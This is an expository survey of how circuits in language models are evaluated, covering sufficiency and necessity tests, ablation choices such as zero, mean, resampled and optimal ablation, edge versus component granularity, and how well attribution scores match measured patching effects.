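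All 26 heads in the IOI circuit passed, but by very different margins. Removing head 0.1 (the number before the point is the layer) reduced the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60 after the other two heads that detect repeated names had been removed. Removing either of two backup heads reduced it only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to about 1% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues chose a suitable $K$ for each head, so their result shows that every head has some effect, but not that every head is important.

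Minimality also doesn't measure the direction of the effect. Head 9.6 normally copies the right name to the output. After Wang and colleagues removed the two other heads that do this, removing 9.6 as well raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The minimality score is an absolute value, so 9.6 passed even though removing it appeared to improve the circuit.

### AND, OR and additive arrangements

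Chen and colleagues explain why sufficiency and necessity favour different components by looking at how a receiving component combines its inputs. In an AND gate, the receiver responds only if all its inputs are intact. In an OR gate, one intact input is enough. In what they call an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

Chen and colleagues also compare the two directions of activation patching: noising, which puts corrupted values into a clean run, and denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run. To show how the two differ, they built a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. The receiver adds the two heads' outputs to get $x$, then computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ for AND, $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ for OR and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ for the additive case, where $\text{ReLU}$ turns negative numbers into 0. When intact, each head outputs 1, except that head 2 outputs 1.5 in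 the additive case.

| Arrangement | Both intact | Only head 1 | Only head 2 | Neither | Effect of noising head 1 | Effect of denoising head 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising one head at a time reveals the inputs of AND and additive arrangements but misses those of an OR arrangement, because the other head is enough on its own. Denoising one head at a time reveals OR and additive inputs but misses those of an AND arrangement, which needs both heads restored.

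Most circuit discovery methods use noising. A noising method that discards edges one after another will usually keep only one input of an OR arrangement. If it tests A first, removing A has no effect, so the method discards it. B is then essential, so the method keeps it. Testing B first would keep A instead. Gradient-based methods score each edge with all the others intact, so they can miss both inputs.

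Chen and colleagues use these rules to derive the smallest circuit that passes each test. For sufficiency, it contains every AND and additive input but only one input from each OR arrangement. For necessity, it contains every OR and additive input but only one input from each AND arrangement. Likewise, in the toy network, the smallest sufficient circuits are {A, C} and {B, C}, while the smallest sets with full necessity are {C} and {A, B}. A researcher who prefers small circuits will therefore choose different components depending on the test.

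The rules assume that the receiver acts directly on the output. If one arrangement feeds another, intervening on one component at a time can miss even more. For example, if we ablate everything in the toy network and then restore only A, the output stays at 0. A and B form an OR arrangement whose result has to pass through C, so restoring A has an effect only if C is intact.

Chen and colleagues propose running a discovery method with both noising and denoising and combining the results. They also compare the two circuits to classify edges. Edges found only by noising belong to AND arrangements, edges found only by denoising belong to OR arrangements, and edges found by both are additive. This classification works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain many additive edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and these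 will be misclassified as AND edges.

To check the classification, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component of GPT-2 small and measured the change in KL divergence. The results fit the definitions. For edges classified as AND, removing one changed the divergence about as much as removing two. Removing one OR edge changed it little, and removing two additive edges changed it much more than removing one.

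The main experiments covered three tasks on GPT-2 small, three discovery methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. At the same size, removing a combined circuit damaged the behaviour more than removing one found by noising alone, so combining noising with denoising improved necessity. The gap was largest for edge attribution patching, the gradient-based method. Combined and noising circuits were about equally sufficient with the other two methods, and circuits found by denoising alone were less sufficient. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, and describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

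The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted how many edges differed between each pair. With a method that learns which edges to keep, pairs of 1,000-edge IOI circuits differed by about 90 more edges on average under noising alone than under the combined approach. With the sequential search, they differed by about 22 more. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra variation to the arbitrary choice among OR inputs. In the learned method, part of the gap could instead come from the combined version averaging two sets of learned values, which tends to reduce random variation.

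In the IOI circuit, OR arrangements nearly always combined heads that do the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, while AND arrangements mostly combined heads with different jobs. This supports the idea that OR edges often represent redundancy.

### Backup heads

In the toy network, B is always active, and removing A leaves B's contribution in place. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, by contrast, change their contribution when researchers ablate other heads. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they tried to remove all copies of a function at once.

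The function was copying the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues called the heads that did this, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, name movers. These three heads had some of the largest direct effects on the logit difference, meaning effects that don't pass through other attention heads. When the team ablated all three and let the rest of the model recompute, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads made up for the loss. Some that had made small positive contributions to the right name became its main contributors. The heads that normally contribute negatively did so less, and one of them, 10.7, began to contribute positively.

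Wang and colleagues added eight of the heads that took over to their circuit as backup name movers. Four behaved much like the original name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the wrong name, and one attended to its second mention. The cut-off of eight was somewhat arbitrary, and replacing some of these heads with others had little effect on the circuit's behaviour.

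The three name movers are among the main direct sources of the behaviour in the intact model, but they account for about 5% of it by the necessity score. The two measurements differ because the direct effect is what a head contributes while everything is working normally, whereas the necessity score is how much performance the model loses after other components have had a chance to compensate.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to compensate for missing components because it was trained with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random. They didn't test this, and they left open whether the compensation occurs on other tasks.

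### General damage and hidden redundancy

With both scores in hand, we can draw different conclusions from the four possible combinations.

| Sufficiency | Necessity | What follows | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The circuit can do the task, and the rest of the model can't | The circuit omits a backup, as {A, C} omits B |
| High | Low | Both the circuit and the rest of the model can do the task | The model normally relies on the circuit, on the rest or on both |
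| Low | High | The model needs something in the circuit, but the circuit alone isn't enough | The circuit performs one step of the task, or its removal causes general damage |
| Low | Low | Neither the circuit nor its removal has much effect on its own | The circuit is irrelevant, like D, or replaceable, like A |

Kim and colleagues found a circuit with low sufficiency and high necessity, although their standard for necessity was lenient. They looked for the heads that GPT-2 Medium uses to complete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They measured performance as the logit of the correct term, C, minus that of the middle term, B. On arguments written with letters, the circuit alone restored the model's full performance, and ablating it lowered performance.

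Kim and colleagues then tested the same heads on arguments made of words. When the premises were true, the circuit was again necessary and recovered much of the model's performance. When the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but could no longer restore the model's performance on its own. They suggest that other heads were bringing in knowledge about the world.

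They support this by also replacing only the subject of the argument, such as "pilots", which shouldn't affect the choice between the other two terms. With letters, the average logit difference didn't change, but with words it fell by 0.66. The effect varied widely between examples (standard deviation 1.27), so the average is only rough evidence of how much the model relies on the particular words.

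The two tests also disagreed across types of syllogism. Of the 15 valid forms that Kim and colleagues tested, five passed both tests, five passed only the necessity test and five passed neither. The definitions may explain part of this imbalance, because any drop in performance counted as necessity, while sufficiency required the circuit to recover the model's performance. On two of the five forms that passed only the necessity test, the model itself was right just 22% and 18% of the time, so there was little correct reasoning for the circuit to support.

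Low necessity can be just as misleading, because a component that scores low on its own may still matter as part of a group. Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of −1.1 on IOI without any of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks after the first, which shows that the model can't do the task without them as a group. Yet each of these blocks looks dispensable when judged alone. The blocks may be able to replace one another, or each may contribute too little to matter by itself.

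The first MLP block has the opposite problem. Ablating it alone also turned the logit difference negative, which gives it a necessity score above 1 for IOI, but this doesn't show that the block specialises in choosing between names. Chang and Bergen found that, in the models they examined, including a retrained GPT-2 small, the parameters that predict the next word from the current word alone were concentrated in this block. Ablating such a subnetwork made the model produce incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token. A model in that state would fail at almost any task, including IOI.

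Ablating the subnetwork damaged general text prediction about as much as ablating a slightly larger subnetwork that Chang and Bergen had trained to preserve the full model's predictions. Ablating a random subnetwork of the same size and layout did almost nothing. This is good evidence that the parameters matter. However, Chang and Bergen tested whether the subnetwork is necessary for next-word prediction in general, whereas the sufficiency test covered predictions from the current word alone. To show that a circuit is specifically necessary for one task, researchers also have to measure how much removing it harms other tasks.

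## How ablation method and level of detail change the scores

Wang and colleagues found that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. If researchers ablate individual edges instead of whole heads, the same circuit can score well over 100%. A sufficiency or necessity score therefore depends on the test procedure as well as the circuit.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested three published circuits to see how much the procedure matters. They describe a test by six choices:

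- the unit, such as whole heads and MLP blocks, neurons or features
- what the ablation replaces: a component's entire output, a single edge, or a whole path from input to output
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether researchers damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether they intervene on the circuit or on its complement

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

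For the IOI circuit, they varied several of these choices and some details of how the score is calculated. The score is the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Resample from single prompts instead of using a mean | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components |
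| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Divide on each prompt, then average | Much higher |
| Average over more prompts to get the mean | Higher |
| Use prompts where the right name comes second, not first | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, but they tested it by keeping whole heads. A head that is kept sends its output to every later component, including those that the circuit doesn't connect it to. The 87% is therefore the score for a larger circuit than the one they described. Ablating edges at the circuit's own token positions matches their hypothesis most closely, and it gave a median score well over 100%. Cutting the extra connections raised the logit difference, which suggests that some of them reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

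The score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the mean used for ablation. A mean over a few prompts still contains traces of the names in those prompts, which may push the model towards particular wrong answers.

The same change can have opposite effects on different circuits. Distinguishing between token positions raised the IOI circuit's score but lowered the score of the second circuit that Miller and colleagues tested, which completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. With edge ablation, this second circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resampling. The researchers who discovered it had resampled whole heads, so using either form of edge ablation instead could have changed how much they trusted their result.

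The third circuit helps Pythia 2.8B recall whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues took the replacement values from a prompt about a player of a different sport, the circuit was right 0% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, which is about what the model scored with everything mean-ablated. This resampling added information about the wrong sport as well as removing information about the right one. The circuit's discoverers only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, and Miller and colleagues accept that the 0% score doesn't refute them.

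Some results hold across different ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt.

Other results depend heavily on the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, replaced everything outside its circuits with activations from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, its circuits for completing Python documentation fell to an accuracy of 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The paper's results fit a pattern in which scores become more sensitive to the method as more edges are ablated. If that pattern holds, the smallest circuits, which make the most informative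 explanations, also have the most sensitive scores.

### What each replacement value tests

Zero ablation also removes what a component contributes on every prompt, which mean ablation and resampling keep. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to choose the right name once the model is going to output one.

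They show the difference between resampling and zero ablation on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact.

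*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* used the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct answer but tested discovery methods based on resampling, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit required under resampling as the correct answer, and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered it perfectly. The correct circuit depended on the choice of ablation, even though the program was completely known.

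### Unfamiliar activations and optimal ablation

Ablation may also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. The network's performance may then fall because the replacement value disrupts later components, even if they did not depend on any information in the original value.

Ablation can remove useful information, which Li and Janson (2024) call "deletion" in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, and it can insert misleading information, which they call "spoofing". Spoofing can make the network treat the prompt as a different one. It can also give later components contradictory information, which leads to activations that never occurred in training.

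To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$, $f_a(x)$ its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ a measure of the difference between the two outputs. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(f_a(x), f(x)\big)\right]$$

In practice, they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

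No replacement that is independent of the prompt does less damage on average than the best constant, $a^*$. This is true of other constants by definition, and a random draw does at least as much damage on average as the best value it might draw. Because $a^*$ also carries no information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute any additional damage from the other methods to spoofing. The proof doesn't cover replacement values from a paired corrupted prompt, because these depend on the clean prompt and may carry information about it.

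To see how the methods differ, suppose a component outputs $h = 1$ on half of all prompts and $h = 3$ on the other half. In one network, the final output is $h$ itself. In another, it is $(h-2)^2$, which equals 1 on every prompt, so the output doesn't depend on which of the two values $h$ has. The table gives the average squared change in the output after ablation.

| Replacement for $h$ | Output is $h$ | Output is $(h-2)^2$ |
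|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 9 |
| Mean, which is 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Value from a random prompt | 2 | 0 |
| Value from a corrupted prompt that always has the other $h$ | 4 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, resampling does more damage than mean ablation because it often inserts the wrong answer. In the second, the network needs no information from $h$, but mean ablation still does damage because it sets $h$ to 2, a value $h$ never takes in normal operation. The optimal constant avoids both problems.

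Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP block in GPT-2 small separately on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling from a random IOI prompt, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On their account, about two-thirds of the damage from mean-ablating a typical component is therefore due to spoofing.

The choice of ablation method also changes how good the circuits look. IOI circuits of 1,000 edges had a loss 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 32% lower than under replacement from corrupted prompts. Li and Janson also compared circuits from an automated search with the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuit's under optimal ablation, while the search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85% lower under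 the other methods. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because Wang and colleagues had studied the mechanism closely, but that argument assumes the manual circuit is nearly right.

Optimal ablation has drawbacks too. The constants are fitted to the task, so they can supply whatever the task's prompts have in common, such as a general bias towards predicting names. The circuit still has to determine which name is right, but it has to do less than it would under zero ablation. The best constants also depend on which components are ablated, so researchers have to fit them again for every circuit. This makes optimal ablation impractical for search methods that test edges one at a time.

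*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation on practical grounds. It acknowledges objections from 2022 that mean ablation can produce unfamiliar activations, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the rest of the model relies on. But in its early experiments, circuits scored well much more easily under activation patching and were less satisfactory as explanations, while mean ablation led to much more complete circuits. High scores are probably easier to reach under patching partly because a corrupted prompt shares most of its content with the clean one, so the circuit has to supply less information.

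Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation helps define the task, so researchers should choose it to suit their question. This is a good answer to complaints that one method removes more information than another, but it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar activations. Setting $h$ to a value that the second made-up network never produces isn't useful for any question about that network.

### Keeping components or keeping edges

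The level of detail matters as much as the replacement value. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured its effect while studying whether models use different circuits for rare and common words. Their task was to copy from a sequence of random words. The model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should predict the target. In the corrupted input, random words replace the repeated five.

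They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They generated three datasets for each condition, then ran the sequential discovery method, which patches one edge at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced the 75 circuits, one for each pairing of model and dataset.

The circuits were evaluated in two ways. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean activations. In source-level evaluation, if any edge from a source is selected, all edges from that source carry clean activations. The largest model has 80,581 edges from 409 sources (the input, 384 heads and 24 MLP blocks), or about 197 edges per source on average.

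The difference was largest for what the paper calls the universal core, the edges that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, the core's accuracy rose from 0.12 at the edge level to about 0.97 at the source level, a rise of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in the smallest model. The core omits many of the circuits' edges but includes 48 to 91% of their components, so source-level evaluation restores many of the missing connections.

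The 85 points don't apply to whole circuits, which in the four larger models already recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy at the edge level and so had little room for improvement. The inflation is greatest when an edge set is badly incomplete, which is when detecting a problem matters most.

Edge-level evaluation lowered the score here but raised it for the IOI circuit, possibly because the metrics differ. Cutting edges that oppose the answer can raise the logit difference above the full model's, whereas accuracy can't exceed 100%. The core also lacked edges that it needed.

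Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the replacement value affected their conclusions. They added to the core the edges found for only one frequency band, then measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the other conditions. Each cell gives the gain on that band, followed by the average gain on the other conditions.

| Model | Corrupted prompt | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
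| Pythia-410m | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.427 / 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

With corrupted prompts, edges helped slightly more on their own band than on others, and the difference was statistically significant. It disappeared under zero ablation and wasn't significant under mean ablation, so the paper attributes it to the resampling. The evidence for that explanation is weak. In the three largest models, zero ablation left accuracy near chance, so there was little gain to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in these models was larger than with corrupted prompts (0.05 to 0.07, compared with 0.02 to 0.03). The broader finding that most of the gain carries over to other bands is better supported.

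### When removing everything does less damage

Shi and colleagues compared the damage from knocking out published circuits with the damage from knocking out random ones. When they replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, knocking out all of GPT-2 small did less damage on two tasks than knocking out only the circuit, even though we might expect removing the whole network to do at least as much. The tasks were IOI and greater-than, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

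When every activation comes from the corrupted prompt, the model gives its answer to that prompt. For IOI, the corrupted prompt contains three other names, so the model should have almost no preference between Mary and John. Its logit difference falls from 3.56 to about 0, a change of 3.56. When only the circuit is knocked out, the rest of the model still processes the prompt with Mary and John, but also receives activations from the prompt with other names. This mixture could push the model towards the wrong name. If the logit difference fell to −1, for example, the change would be 4.56.

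This explanation is plausible, but Shi and colleagues didn't establish it. They also considered whether every edge in the circuit is essential, so that knocking out any of them does similar damage. Their own results count against this, because they could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the greater-than circuit's without much effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

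The anomaly can push a necessity score above 1. In the example above, the score would be 4.56/3.56, or 1.28. The model can't depend on a circuit for more than all of its performance, so a score above 1 means that it performs worse with the circuit ablated than with everything ablated, perhaps because the replacement values pushed it toward wrong answers.

The ablation method also affects comparisons with random circuits. As the random circuits grew, the published circuits' relative importance fell under zero ablation but stayed constant under corrupted-prompt ablation, so a larger random circuit didn't provide a tougher comparison in the latter case. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with corrupted prompts. Repeating the test with another replacement value is a sensible check. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ran its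 main experiments with zero ablation and repeated them with mean ablation.

### Settings to keep the same for the circuit and its baseline

A random baseline shows what is special about a circuit only if both are tested the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses one mean-ablation procedure for all its circuits, including those made of edges. *Circuit Condensation* uses corrupted prompts throughout, and on IOI it found a median accuracy of 0.52 after removing its circuits and 0.98 after removing the same number of random edges. The following settings have to match for the circuit and the baseline.

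| Setting | What to keep the same |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | the metric, the prompts and the order of averaging and dividing |
| Replacement value | the method, the corrupted prompts, and the number and type of prompts behind any mean |
| Fitted constants | the fitting procedure, run again for each random subset |
| Level of detail | whole components or edges, and whether a selected source keeps its other outgoing edges |
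| Token positions | all positions, or the same rule for choosing them |
| Intervention | damage or repair, applied to the subset or to its complement |
| Scale | the scores of the intact and the fully ablated model |

If the constants in optimal ablation were fitted only for the circuit, the random subsets would run with constants chosen for a different set of components. They would score worse for a reason unrelated to which components they contain.

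Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of each component in a circuit, which can make a comparison with a random circuit unfair even when all these settings match. The circuits in Pythia-1.4b contain 2.8% of its edges on average. The same number of edges drawn at random would be spread over nearly all the model's components, so source-level evaluation would retain about 98% of the network. A discovered circuit with its edges concentrated in fewer components would retain much less. Edge-level evaluation avoids this by keeping exactly the same number of edges in both circuits.

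## Calibration: do attribution scores match measured effects?

Sufficiency and necessity tests apply to a finished circuit, while calibration concerns the attribution scores used to choose its components. If those scores are wrong, a discovery method can leave out a component that matters, and a paper that reports the scores as effect sizes will misstate how much each component contributes. Researchers check the scores by patching the components and comparing the measured effects with the scores.

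### Correlation, error and slope

Suppose each of several components has an attribution score $a_i$ and a measured effect $s_i$. There are four common ways to compare the scores with the effects.

| Measure | How to compute it | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, $r$ | covariance of $a$ and $s$, divided by the product of their standard deviations | 1 |
| Spearman correlation, $\rho$ | the Pearson correlation of the ranks | 1 |
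| Mean absolute error | the average of $\lvert a_i - s_i \rvert$ | 0 |
| Slope $\beta$ and intercept $\alpha$ | the line $s = \alpha + \beta a$ that fits best by least squares | $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 0$ |

The Pearson correlation is high when the points lie close to a rising straight line, however steep the line is. The Spearman correlation depends only on how the scores and effects are ranked. Neither changes if we multiply every score by ten, but the mean absolute error does. Barez and colleagues call this error the effect-size error and treat a low value as the sign of good calibration. They also allow normalised or rank-based measures when scores and effects are on different scales. That is reasonable when a method's scores have no natural unit, but a rank-based measure can't show whether the scores are the right size.

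A slope below 1 usually means that the differences between components' scores are too large, and a slope above 1 usually means that they are too small. If the intercept is above 0, components with a score of 0 have some positive effect on average. The points can be widely scattered around the line even when the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, so we also need the error.

In a hypothetical example, two methods score four components with measured effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. The first method gives 1, 2, 4 and 10, which are all ten times too large. The second gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, which is exactly right for three components but misses the most important one.

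| | Scores of 1, 2, 4, 10 | Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | −0.42 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | −0.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 3.825 | 0.25 |
| Slope | 0.1 | −1 |
| Intercept | 0 | 0.6 |

A third method that gave every component a score of 0 would have a mean error of 0.425. The first method ranks the components perfectly, but its mean error is nine times that.

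Which fault matters depends on how we use the scores. To build a circuit from the $k$ highest-scoring components, we only need the scores to be in the right order, so the first method is ideal. With the second method, we would choose the component with an effect of 0.4 first and the one with an effect of 1.0 last.

Both methods fail with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, we should keep the two components whose effects are at least that large. The first method keeps all four components, and the second keeps only one, which doesn't have the largest effect.

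The first method's scores are useless for reporting effect sizes as they stand. We can easily fix them by measuring a few effects, finding the slope of 0.1, and multiplying all the scores by it, but no rescaling can fix the second method's scores.

Some uses of attribution scores don't depend on their overall scale. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained language models to make choices for fictional characters, then asked the models to report the preferences behind those choices. They computed attribution scores for both tasks and compared the two sets by cosine similarity, which ignores overall scale. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models whose reports matched their choices and 0.08 in 32 models whose reports did not. These averages would be the same if every score were ten times too large, but they could change if each component's score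 were wrong by a different factor.

The mean error can also be misleadingly low, because most components in a large network do very little. If we add 96 inert components to the four above and the second method correctly scores them all 0, its mean error falls from 0.25 to 0.01, although it still misses the largest effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) avoids this by using top-5 relative error, which is the mean absolute error over the five components with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of the measured effects.

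The largest errors are worth examining separately. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error on test prompts. Each component's errors tended to go in the same direction, and its error on one set of prompts was a good predictor of its error on another, so averaging over more prompts won't remove these errors.

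### Across components or across inputs

Researchers can compute a correlation over different things. Barez and colleagues fix a set of components $S$ and correlate its score with its measured effect across inputs:

$$\text{agreement}(S) = \rho_{x}\big(a(S,x),\ s(S,x)\big)$$

When studies check attribution patching, they more often correlate scores with measured effects across components, as in the four-component example. The two correlations can disagree completely. Here are the effects of two heads on three prompts, with scores from two made-up methods.

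| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head P: measured effect | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Head P: first method | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Head P: second method | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Head Q: measured effect | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Head Q: first method | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Head Q: second method | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first method multiplies P's effects by ten and divides Q's by ten. A correlation computed across prompts for one head at a time is unaffected by this scaling, so it is perfect for each head, even though the method ranks the heads in the wrong order on every prompt. The second method ranks the heads correctly on every prompt, and its average score for each head equals the head's average effect, but its correlation across prompts is −1 for both heads.

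Selecting components for a circuit requires comparing them, so the relevant correlation is the one across components. The correlation across inputs is useful for finding the prompts on which a known circuit matters. A paper that reports "the correlation between attribution and patching" should specify which of the two it computed.

### How well scores and effects agree in practice

Agreement between attribution scores and measured effects can vary greatly between models, even when the same team uses the same procedure. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction. They corrupted the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that wasn't in the scene, and deleting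 the instruction. They computed attribution scores for the layers of the part that generates movements, and ran activation patching on a subset of those layers. The metric was a loss that compares the model's predictions with a recorded demonstration.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 (p = 0.49) | 0.097 (p = 0.45) |

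For GR00T N1.7, the attribution scores predicted the order of the measured effects very well. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the scores also closely approximated the size of the effects, but a correlation can't establish that, because scores of 1, 2, 4 and 10 correlate perfectly with effects a tenth as large. The slope of the measured effects against the scores would show whether their sizes match.

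For π0.5, attribution scores did not correlate significantly with measured effects. Attribution patching systematically underestimated the effects of most layers, especially the early ones. It failed worst on the corruption that reversed directions, for which it predicted the largest positive effect of the five corruptions, while patching gave a negative one. In four layers, the scores had the wrong sign: they were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were strongly negative.

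Reversed directions don't explain the whole discrepancy. Excluding them raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251 (p = 0.07) but barely changed the Pearson correlation, which was then 0.097. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in several ways, so we can't use it to determine what makes attribution patching reliable. It does show that attribution scores need to be checked on each new model, even after a good result on another.

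A result from reward models looks even worse for attribution, but it concerns a different kind of score. A reward model reads an answer and gives it a single number for quality, and developers use these numbers to train language models. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two such models with 32 layers each, and treated each layer's attention and each layer's MLP block as one component, which makes 64. The final reward is a weighted sum of the entries in the last residual stream:

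$$r = w^\top h_{\text{final}} + b$$

Because the stream is the sum of the components' outputs, each component has an exact share of the reward, $w^\top$ times its output. Nadaf used this share as the attribution score. The score involves no gradient and leaves out a component's effects through later components.

Nadaf measured each component's effect by patching its activations from the rejected answer in a pair into the run on the preferred answer. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the absolute attribution scores and the absolute measured effects.

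| Quality judged | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLP blocks had the highest attribution scores, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward. Patching showed the largest effects for the first MLP block (30.31), the second (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09), and almost no effect for the late MLP blocks.

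The late blocks' high scores are well supported, since the last MLP block was among the top ten in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each model and quality. The correlations in the table have weaker support because each comes from a single pair of answers. Nadaf acknowledges this and treats the individual values as point estimates. One extreme component can also dominate a Pearson correlation. For ArmoRM on correctness, for example, the Pearson correlation was +0.42, while the Spearman correlation was +0.125.

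Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate for a missing late block but nothing downstream can make up for a missing early one. The claim about early blocks is plausible, because they feed everything that follows and a direct share of the reward leaves those effects out. But redundancy can't explain the gap for the last MLP block, because no later component can compensate for its loss. A more likely reason is that the two numbers have different reference points. If the block adds about as much reward to the rejected answer as to the preferred one, its share is large, but swapping its output on one answer for its output on the other changes little.

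The patching results may also be a poor standard for judging the scores, since much of the measured effect could be general disruption. An effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward difference of 6.4 between the two answers in a helpfulness pair. The two answers are different texts whose words don't line up by position, so patching the first MLP block mixes the early processing of one text with the rest of the run on another.

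So these correlations show that a component's direct share of an output can't be used in place of its total effect, but not that gradient-based scores fail on reward models. Earlier results on the name movers in GPT-2 small had already suggested the difference between direct share and total effect.

Other studies check agreement more loosely. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that determine its choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Gradient-based scores peaked at layer 24, with a second peak at layers 31 to 35. On a different set of prompts, activation patching ranked the attention in layer 24 first, followed by the MLP blocks in layers 35 and 31. Agreement across two sets of prompts is good evidence about where to look, but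 it doesn't show whether a component with twice the score has twice the effect.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, replaces a model's MLP blocks with a larger number of features that are easier to interpret. It then draws an attribution graph for one prompt, where each edge is the linear contribution of one feature to another. With the attention patterns held fixed, a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The arithmetic is therefore correct for the replacement model, but the original model may respond differently, so the paper had to check the whole graph of scores against it.

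To find out, they changed groups of features in the original model, usually by flipping the sign of their activations, and recorded the effects on later groups and the answer. On the prompt "36+59=", suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 disrupted the features that compute the last digit of the sum but left those that estimate its size mostly intact, as predicted from the graph. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

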